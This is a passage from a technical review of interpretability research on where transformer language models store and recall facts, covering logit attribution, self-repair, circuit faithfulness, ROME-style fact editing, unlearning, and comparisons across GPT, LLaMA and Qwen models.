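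Subject heads often add irrelevant attributes. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote many sports or many countries, largely regardless of the subject. The MLP layers at the last token mostly do the same.

Head 15 in layer 22 is a mixed head, drawing on both the relation's tokens and the subject's tokens. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", its contribution through the relation's tokens adds 1.08 to the logit of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball". Its contribution through the subject's tokens puts "basketball" ahead, with totals of 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games".

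Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that push against the answer. To see how much each group matters to the final prediction, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the logits and measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. For "is in the country of", the intact loss was 0.51:

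| Direct path removed | Increase in loss | New loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.51 | 60% |
| Subject heads | 250% | 1.79 | 17% |
| Relation heads | 710% | 4.13 | 2% |
| Mixed heads | 375% | 2.42 | 9% |
| MLP layers | 207% | 1.57 | 21% |

Relation heads matter most here, presumably because without them the model is much less likely to name any country. The pattern varies by relation. For an athlete's sport, removing the subject heads' direct path raised the loss by only 17%, compared with 483% for the MLP layers. For a food's main nutrient, the increase was 191% for subject heads and 11% for relation heads.

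These results are good evidence that no single group produces the answer alone, but weaker evidence about the groups' relative importance, because the groups differ in size and the table has no matched controls. The country relation also has only seven subjects, and the same prompts were used to classify the heads and to test them.

The leakage that Geva and colleagues warned about occurs in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One head there attended only to the relation's tokens but promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted much the same sports for every athlete. Information about the subject had therefore reached the head through the relation's tokens, a path that blocking the last token's attention to the subject would not have cut.

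### The Hydra effect

Removing a layer often lowers the answer's logit by less than the layer contributed. To explain why, McGrath and colleagues measured how removing a layer changed the direct contribution of every later layer. They tested every layer of a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 CounterFact prompts.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to increase its contribution to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads when it loses one. Other attention layers hardly changed, but late MLP layers also responded. In the intact model, these often lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed.

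Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the removed layer was in the middle of the model. After removals in earlier layers, later attention layers provided much of the compensation, but at layer 23 the MLP layers provided nearly all of it. At that layer, the size of the compensation also closely followed the size of the removed contribution (a linear fit explained 92% of the variance).

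The arithmetic is simple if the final normalisation stays fixed:

observed drop = direct contribution removed − compensation by later layers

With 70% compensation, ablating a layer that adds 2.0 to the logit of "Seattle" would lower that logit by only 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6. Ranking layers by ablation effect would put this layer below a second one that adds 0.8 and gets no compensation, although the first contributes more than twice as much in the intact model.

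Removing a component can also produce a drop of zero for two different reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. In one version, a later component always cancels the first component's contribution, so that contribution never affects the output. In the other, the first component does affect the normal output, but a later component that is otherwise inactive supplies the missing value when the first one fails. The drop is the same in both cases, but they can be distinguished by comparing the later component's output before and after the removal.

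It is unclear why models repair themselves like this. Earlier work on GPT-2 small attributed the model's backup heads to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the full explanation. They speculate that parts of a network may occasionally fail during ordinary training, which would favor having backups. They tested only whole layers, so they did not establish which heads compensate.

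### Cutting a direct path or removing a group

Self-repair makes the result depend on how much of the model the experimenter allows to respond. Continuing the hypothetical example, let layer A add 2.0 to the "Seattle" logit. A backup layer, B, normally adds 0.5 but adds 1.9 when A is missing:

| Intervention | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|
| Remove A | 0.6 |
| Remove B | 0.5 |
| Remove both | 2.5 |
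| Cut only A's direct path | 2.0 |

Cutting the direct path removes A's contribution from the final sum but leaves A's output in place for every later layer, so B receives its normal input and its output does not change. Chughtai and colleagues chose this method because they expected self-repair to mask the effects of ordinary ablation. The method measures A's direct contribution in the intact model, but not what the model would lose without A. As with direct logit attribution, MLP layers at the subject would score zero.

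Removing A and B together causes a drop of 2.5, more than twice the sum of the separate drops, 1.1, which suggests that one was acting as a backup for the other. Finding B is harder in practice because its importance shows only once A is removed. Removing a larger group also does more general damage, so the test needs a matched control group of the same size.

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, removed MLP layers in groups of seven. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and kept only those that the model had answered correctly. A window of seven layers slid upwards from layer 8 in steps of four. For each position, they set the MLP outputs to zero and computed:

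score = log P(answer, intact model) − log P(answer, window removed)

The score peaked at layers 12–18 in Llama and Qwen and at layers 20–26 in Mistral, although in Qwen the effect was more spread out. They also compared MLP layers with attention layers, without saying which model they used:

| Outputs set to zero | Score | Answer's probability divided by about |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 9.59 | 14,600 |
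| Attention | 3.86 | 47 |
| Both | 8.44 | 4,600 |

Removing both the attention and MLP outputs does less harm than removing the MLP outputs alone, so the effects are not additive. Without the MLP layers, the attention layers in the window may pass on damaged information, in which case removing them as well would help.

The comparison does not show that attention matters less for recall, because when a window of attention layers is missing, the layers before and after it can still carry the subject's information to the last token. The choice of windows also limits the claim about depth. Ryu and colleagues skipped layers 0–7 because they expected those layers to handle general language processing, but Geva and colleagues found the strongest effect on enrichment in early MLP layers.

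Removing the peak window greatly lowered the probability of names, numbers and answers but barely changed that of function words, which suggests that the large drops did not occur simply because the model had stopped working. However, function words are easier to guess from nearby text, so a damaged model might still predict them. The effect also appears in false answers, where very high scores were more common for the made-up tokens than for the others. The peak layers therefore seem to support specific factual claims, whether or not they are correct.

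### Keeping only the circuit

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a proposed circuit in GPT-2 Medium was sufficient for recall by keeping only that circuit, rather than removing a few components. They found their circuits with ACDC, setting an edge to zero if doing so hardly lowered the log-probability of the right answer. The remaining circuits, one for each kind of knowledge, contained less than 10% of the original graph.

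In the circuit for "The official language of France is", one head in layer 14 attends to the relation and outputs words such as "language". Another head in the same layer moves information from "France" to the last token, and its output already contains "French". An MLP layer combines their outputs, after which "French" is the top candidate. When Yao and colleagues removed the head that moves information from "France", the probabilities of "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" rose. Removing the head that attends to the relation made words such as "a" and "that" more likely. Both results fit the additive account, but they come from a single fact.

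The main test was whether the right answer stayed among the top ten predictions. The table gives the share of facts for which it did, for the four factual relations:

| Relation | Facts used to find the circuit: model | Same facts: circuit | New facts: model | New facts: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark's country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
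| Country's language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Yao and colleagues tested 14 kinds of knowledge, which also included grammar, common sense and social biases. The average across all 14 fell from 0.98 to 0.73 on the facts used to find the circuit. On new facts it rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.47, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. Yao and colleagues conclude that the circuits hold much of the relevant knowledge, and suggest that other components had been adding noise. Later research has built on their circuits, including work on hallucination in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025).

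The scores support a weaker conclusion. The 0.73 was measured on the same facts used to choose which edges to keep, so it probably overstates how well the circuits work. On new facts, the circuit for countries' languages scored 0.75 and the full model scored 0.16, so the circuit is much more accurate than the model but a poor match for the behaviour it should explain. The random circuits are also a weak baseline, because deleting over 90% of a model's edges at random is likely to break it.

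The top-ten measure adds to the problem. Because there are few common languages, a circuit that promotes all of them will often rank the right one in its top ten without identifying the person or country. In Chughtai and colleagues' account, relation heads and late MLP layers promote answers in this way. A circuit could therefore score highly by detecting what kind of answer the prompt needs, without recalling the fact.

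Miller and colleagues raise a more general objection to faithfulness scores, which measure how closely a circuit reproduces the full model. A common faithfulness score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

The result depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including what replaces the removed activations, whether to cut whole components or single edges, and which token positions to alter. The seven earlier studies they compared each combined these choices differently. Scores for established circuits changed substantially with the method. One of their case studies is a published circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

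Two tests of a circuit can differ in strictness even though they sound equivalent. In the first, a researcher runs the original prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations. In the second, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's clean activations. The second test is more lenient when the circuit consists of particular edges, because the restored components also send clean information along edges outside the circuit.

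Scores above 1 need as much explanation as scores near 0. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied how models interpret ambiguous sentences, and one of its circuits in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, meaning its logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. A circuit can score this high by leaving out components that oppose the answer, even though those components contribute to the model's behavior.

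A stricter test of factual recall would use new facts that the full model recalls correctly and compare the right answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as "Seattle" with "Paris". Promoting cities in general would then not improve the score.

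## Editing a fact to test where it is stored

Most of the tests so far change a model's activations during a run, not its weights. If a layer's weights store a fact, editing them should change the fact, and should work better than editing weights elsewhere. Meng and colleagues designed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP layer, to check their causal tracing results this way. Those results had pointed to middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject.

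### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues treat an MLP layer's second matrix, W, as a memory. The vector of neuron activations, k, is a key, and the output, Wk, is the value stored under it. If the key represents "Space Needle" and the value leads the model to answer "Seattle", replacing that value with one for "Paris" should make the model answer "Paris" instead.

ROME first computes the key, k\*. It puts each of 50 short random texts before the subject, records the neuron activations at the last subject token, and averages them.

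Next it uses gradient descent to search for the new value, v\*, an output vector that makes "Paris" likely when inserted at that token. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", and it does not alter any weights.

Finally, ROME changes W so that the key produces the new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. W′ maps k\* exactly to v\*, and of all the matrices that do this, it changes the existing associations least, as measured by squared error. The change is called rank-one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

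For example, let keys have two entries and let C be the identity matrix. Suppose W turns k\* = (1, 0) into (2, 0), and the new value is (0, 3). The edit adds (−2, 3) to the output for k\*. It doesn't change the output for a subject with the key (0, 1), but it adds 0.6 × (−2, 3) = (−1.2, 1.8) to the output for a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8). An edit can therefore also change the outputs for subjects with similar keys.

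A successor from the same group, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

### Why the edits seemed to confirm the tracing

Meng and colleagues inserted false facts from CounterFact into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the true one, both on the edited prompt and on rewordings of it. For neighbouring subjects they counted the opposite, since the true object should stay ahead. The table shows the percentage of successes over 7,500 records:

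| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still described Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

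Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and edits around layer 18 generalised best to rewordings. Layer 18 is among the middle layers where tracing had found large effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

However, this agreement was between averages. Tracing effects and edit success can both peak in the middle layers on average, even if the layer with the largest tracing effect for a particular fact is no better to edit than another layer.

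### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and traced each one with windows of five MLP layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside layers 4–9, the usual range for editing, such as at layers 1–3 or 16–20.

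They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

P is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96 / 0.98 = 0.98.

If edits work best where tracing locates a fact, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in rewrite scores each measure could explain:

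| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% probably reflects the last layer more than the others. ROME averaged above 96% at every other tested layer, but it can hardly work at the last one because no later attention layer remains to move the edited output. Scores at the other layers were so close to the maximum that tracing had little variation to explain.

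Success on rewordings is a fairer test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of its variance, leaving more for tracing to explain. Tracing still explained only another 2.4 percentage points. The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

To address the objection that every layer may hold part of each fact, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points.

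### Five kinds of edit

Inserting a false answer differs from causal tracing, which starts from a damaged subject and tries to recover the true answer. Hase and colleagues wondered whether tracing would predict a more similar kind of edit. They tried four variants alongside the original, using ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Their example is the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain:

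| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | give the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | answer "Spain" despite a noisy subject | 3.2 |

The relationship between tracing results and editing success was strongest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. This is the only variant that edits the model's response to a noisy subject, so Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship to the noise. The edit has to supply information that the noise removed, much as a restored activation does. Even here, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose one.

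### What a successful edit can show

These results show that a successful edit at a layer does not imply that the layer stored the fact. ROME searches for an output vector that makes the later layers produce the new answer. Its success shows that those layers can use that vector, which could be true even if the edited layer had no part in recalling the old answer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, a successful edit in one of them cannot show which one the model was using.

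The causal effect measured by tracing, whether restoring a clean activation brings back "Seattle", does not depend on what happens when someone later edits the weights. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing is a test of where the model carries information about a fact, while editing is a test of where to intervene to change its answer. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works best on average.

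In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe one way an edit could succeed at a layer that does not hold the fact. They studied patches that change an activation along a single direction. Suppose an MLP layer's activations have two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on the layer's output. The second could change the answer but is normally zero, so they call it dormant. The activations are (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B.

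Patching B from A along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 moves B's activation to (0, 1). The difference between the prompts in the useless coordinate changes the dormant one, giving it a value it had on neither prompt. The answer may change as intended, even though the model was not using this layer to distinguish the prompts. Makelov and colleagues show that such patches correspond approximately to rank-one weight edits, and suggest that this explains Hase and colleagues' results. Their work shows that edits can work this way, but not how often ROME's do.

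Better editing methods can make a successful edit weaker evidence of where something is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness, not factual recall, in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. They used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A simple intervention on these heads made answers more truthful than the same intervention on random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which would normally count as good evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness. They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the selected set, which did about as well as fine-tuning heads throughout the model. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each enough on their own. The selected heads had done better at first because the simple intervention was weak and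 happened to suit them.

### Choosing a layer in newer models

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using a more stable version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for all facts. On CounterFact, the single layer reached 98.7% of the accuracy achieved with the best layer for each fact in GPT-2 XL, and at least 99.9% in the other two models. The gap was larger for biographical passages, where the single layer scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and the best layer for each passage scored 0.89.

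A single layer can work well for editing many facts, which would not be possible if each fact had its own layer and edits worked only there. The best layer also does not have to be in any particular place. For CounterFact in Gemma3-12B, rewrite accuracy was 1.000 at layer 35 and 0.994 at layer 8. In GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer was best for leaving other facts unchanged, presumably because edits there change very little.

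Causal tracing is still better than guessing when it is used to choose one layer for a whole model. Datta and colleagues compared it with random layers and with their own method, which picks the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers have the largest inner product. The table gives their overall score, which combines several measures of success, on a set of factual questions:

| Model | Random layers | Tracing | Gradient method |
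|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

The random score averages only three layers, so it is a rough baseline. Still, the results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because tracing can identify a range of layers that is good to edit on average without identifying the best layer for a given fact.

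Some editing methods still choose which layers to edit separately for each fact. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) selects the MLP layer whose neurons respond most strongly to the fact and edits it together with its two neighbouring layers. Datta and colleagues' results suggest that choosing layers separately for each fact adds little, at least on short factual prompts.

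### Editing the lookup stage

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue, in reply to Hase and colleagues, that the value of localisation depends on the method and on what counts as success. They fine-tuned only selected components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to make the models forget or change facts. Causal tracing and attribution patching select components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that this favours components that extract an answer, and that editing them leaves the knowledge itself in place, where a different prompt could still retrieve it.

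They therefore looked for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at every layer and chose roughly layers 2 to 8, where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early MLP layers enrich the subject's representation. For CounterFact, they first found the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then the MLP layers that most affect the answer through those components.

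On the prompts used for training, nearly every choice of components worked. The differences appeared when Guo and colleagues asked for the same facts as multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy after training the models to forget which athletes play basketball, so lower is better:

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
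| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Training the components chosen by attribution patching stopped the model from recalling the fact with one kind of prompt but not with another. However, training the whole model did nearly as well as training the lookup layers, and both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

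Editing the lookup layers had a clearer advantage for changing individual athletes' sports. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than it did with the other selections.

Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts returned when the edited components had been chosen by tracing, compared with about 20% when the lookup layers had been edited. Training the whole model or random components was also competitive on this test. On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% of the facts whichever components had been edited, so the test could not distinguish the methods.

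This is better evidence about where a fact is stored than a changed answer on one prompt, because an edit that merely overrides the output should fail when the question is asked in another form. It does not overturn Hase and colleagues' result, because Guo and colleagues chose components for whole sets of facts and did not test whether the best place to edit varies from fact to fact.

### Sign errors in mathematics

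*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch on a different task, in which researchers could locate a behaviour but not change it. The behaviour was writing wrong plus and minus signs in determinants and integration by parts. The researchers steered activations during a run and did not edit weights. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Mistral, Phi, Llama and Qwen families.

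When a model wrote the wrong sign, researchers measured how far that sign's logit exceeded the correct sign's at each layer. The gap was largest in the last quarter of the network for 70–100% of errors, depending on the model and task. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at late layers that contributed strongly to the sign. This flipped 4% to 93% of the wrong minus signs in held-out cases, while subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 across the whole experiment.

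Phi-4 had the most consistently late peaks (97% and 100% on the two tasks) but flipped only about 4% of the time on each. About 15 of its layers write the sign redundantly. On determinants, the wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, and removing the contributions of the 15 MLP layers with the highest attribution scores reduced that lead by only 1.34.

The localisation measure is coarse, since it records only whether the peak comes late, and it was high for every model. A finer map might predict steering better. Successful steering also does not show that a direction represents the mistake. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same subtraction changed 131 of 138 *correct* minus signs on determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction represented "minus" and not the mistake.

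## Repeating the tests in LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-style models, where the best-known tracing, ablation and editing results pointed to MLP layers at the last subject token. Choe and colleagues (EMNLP, November 2025) ran restoration and removal tests on 17 models to see whether the same holds in other families. They report that it mostly does in LLaMA models, but that in Qwen models the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLP layers. Their study is the broadest direct comparison of the two kinds of layer, but its tests gave conflicting results for Qwen, so the conclusion there depends on which test one trusts.

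### Seventeen models and three tests

The 17 models include five GPT models (four sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-J), three LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, and four models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made its four by training three existing Qwen models and one LLaMA model further on text from its larger R1 model, a process known as distillation. These four therefore test whether further training changes the pattern, but they are not a separate model family.

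For each model, Choe and colleagues used 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. They ran three tests at the last subject token, treating attention outputs and MLP outputs separately:

| Test | Intervention | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring | put a clean output back into a run with a noisy subject | rise in the right answer's probability |
| Severing | restore a clean residual vector in the noisy run, but hold attention or MLP outputs at their noisy values | share of that rise lost |
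| Zeroing | set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero in an ordinary run | related words among the model's top 50 tokens |

The restoring and severing tests follow the causal tracing experiments of Meng and colleagues and use the same noise strength. The zeroing test adapts the experiment in which Geva and colleagues removed layer outputs at the subject.

### Restoring and severing

In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoration had its largest effects in early MLP layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the distilled DeepSeek model based on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had large effects. For the other Qwen sizes, Choe and colleagues say that early attention and early MLP layers contribute jointly, which is a weaker claim than the one in their abstract.

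They then measured how unevenly the effects were spread over the layers, using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2L Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the normalised average effect of restoring layer i, and L is the number of layers. G is 0 if every layer has the same effect and approaches 1 if a single layer accounts for all of it. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its distilled version, the attention effects were highly concentrated around layer 4. Choe and colleagues severed the peak layer of each kind and recorded how much of the restored effect disappeared:

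| Model | Peak attention layer | Effect lost | Peak MLP layer | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 31.32% | 15 | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8 | 10.82% | 3 | 89.40% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4 | 8.25% | 4 | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 | −0.14% | 5 | 83.60% |

Suppose restoring a vector in the Qwen model raises the probability of "Seattle" by 40 percentage points. Severing attention would leave 36.7 points, but severing the MLP layer would leave only 6.6. The negative number for the DeepSeek model means the effect grew very slightly.

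Qwen looks almost the same as LLaMA on this test. Attention matters most in GPT-2 XL, which is supposed to be the clearest case of recall through MLP layers. MLP layers also mattered far more than attention in Qwen in severing tests across layers 0–15 and, later, across every layer.

Choe and colleagues cite the Gini coefficients as further evidence for the importance of attention in Qwen. But the coefficient measures how concentrated the effects are in a few layers, not how large they are, so a higher coefficient for attention does not show that attention matters more than the MLP layers. For example, suppose four attention layers had effects of 8, 1, 1 and 0 points, and the MLP layers at the same depths had effects of 12, 9, 9 and 6. The Gini coefficient would be 0.60 for attention and 0.125 for the MLP layers, even though the MLP layer would have the larger effect at every depth.

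### Zeroing layers and counting related words

Because severing attention had so little effect in Qwen, Choe and colleagues turned to zeroing. They set attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers, starting at each layer in turn, and collected the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens. To judge these tokens, they adapted the attributes rate that Geva and colleagues had used, again drawing the candidate words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject:

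objects rate = 100 × (top-50 tokens that match a candidate) / 50

The attributes rate required an exact match. Choe and colleagues worried that this would penalise larger models for choosing different words with the same meaning. They therefore used Sentence-BERT, a model that gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, and counted a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. With this threshold, "city" matches "urban" (0.86) and "computer" matches "laptop" (0.71), but "movie" does not match "cinema" (0.68).

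The objects rate doesn't check whether the model gives the right object, so it is better suited to testing whether the model retains some knowledge about the subject. Suppose that 15 of the top 50 tokens for the Space Needle match a candidate, including "Seattle", "tower" and "Washington", which gives a rate of 30%. If zeroing some layers removes only "Seattle", the model has lost the answer, but the rate only falls to 28%. If zeroing instead removes ten of the other words and leaves "Seattle" at the top, the rate falls to 10% even though the model still recalls the fact.

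In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, zeroing early MLP layers lowered the objects rate substantially. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its distilled version, zeroing early attention layers also lowered it substantially, and most of the other Qwen models behaved similarly. This is consistent with the restoration result that early attention matters in Qwen.

The size of the drop is hard to compare between models because five layers make up 10% of GPT-2 XL's 48, 18% of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's 28, and 31% of LLaMA-3.2-1B's 16. Comparing attention with MLP layers inside one model avoids this problem.

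### Did severing fail to suppress attention?

Choe and colleagues conclude that severing understates the role of attention. They argue that when they block one attention layer, information can reach the same place through others. Severing an MLP layer interrupts the flow directly because the layer works on each token separately. They consider zeroing more reliable because it blocks the outputs completely.

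Other routes plausibly exist, but they would not make the severing result wrong. If information can get around an attention layer, the model does not depend on that layer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits include this arrangement, where either component is enough to produce the answer, so restoring one brings the answer back but removing only one does no harm.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found this kind of redundancy in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each. They first copied the subject's vector from one layer into all later layers to find the earliest layer where it needed no more processing. On average, this was around layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen.

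They then searched for a minimal set of layers that could process the subject up to that point, while the skipped layers received activations from a prompt about a different subject. When they let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a second set that also produced the answer for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the deeper layers can produce the answer, but not that they do so in an ordinary run. They also patched whole layers, so the experiment does not compare attention with MLP layers. But since these second sets are about equally common in the two models, redundancy alone is a poor explanation for any difference between the families.

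Severing can also understate the role of attention when a subject has several tokens. Suppose an attention layer at "Needle" collects information from "Space". In the severing test, the experimenter restores a clean vector only at "Needle", while "Space" is still noisy. The attention layer therefore collects noise from "Space" even when it isn't severed, so severing it changes little. Restoring the layer's clean output instead brings in information that it had collected from a clean "Space". Early attention could therefore show a large effect when restored and almost none when severed, even if it mainly combines the tokens of the subject's name for the MLP layers.

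Choe and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the full explanation. They repeated the restoration test on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, where attention has no other subject tokens to collect information from, and early attention still stood out in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. (In all the models they tested this way, restoration at the token just after the subject also became more effective.) However, attention heads can attend to their own position, so a clean attention output may still carry the subject's identity to later MLP layers. Severing attention on single-token subjects would be informative because there are no other noisy subject tokens.

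The zeroing result doesn't establish that severing failed either, because the two tests differ in several ways. Severing the peak layers used a noisy subject, altered single layers and measured the right answer's probability, whereas zeroing used a clean subject, altered five layers together and counted related words. Any of these differences could explain why attention looked more important. A direct check would be to zero the same five attention layers and measure the probability of the right answer.

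The simplest account that fits all three tests is that Qwen needs both kinds of layer, with early attention passing on information about the subject and MLP layers turning it into something the model can use to answer. This would explain why restoring attention helps, why zeroing it does damage, and why severing an MLP layer removes over 80% of the effect. The tests don't show that the attention layers *store* the facts, because none of them distinguishes storing a fact from supplying the information needed to look it up.

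### Exceptions within the families

The contrast between families is also less regular than the four models in the severing table suggest. This table gives the layers that each test picked out in the models for which Choe and colleagues describe both results:

| Model | Restoring | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | MLP | attention |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MLP | MLP |
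| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | MLP | MLP |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | attention | attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | attention | attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | both | inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | both | both |

LLaMA-3.2-3B is the hardest model to classify. Restoring its attention outputs at the last subject token had no clear effect, but zeroing its early attention layers clearly lowered the objects rate. If zeroing is the more reliable test, as Choe and colleagues argue, the model belongs with the Qwen models. Its size does not explain why it differs from the other LLaMA models, since the smaller and larger ones both depend mainly on MLP layers.

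Judged by restoration instead, GPT-2 Large is an exception among the GPT models. Restoring its early attention outputs had a significant effect, as it did in Qwen. GPT-2 Small and Medium have fewer layers but showed no significant effect, so the exception doesn't support an earlier suggestion that early attention matters more in models with few layers.

Training the distilled models on R1's output does not seem to have moved recall to a different kind of layer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B relies on early MLP layers, like LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the distilled Qwen models generally show a contribution from early attention, like the Qwen models they came from. This conclusion is less certain because the result for the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model was inconsistent, which Choe and colleagues leave for future work.

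### Other tests of Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral

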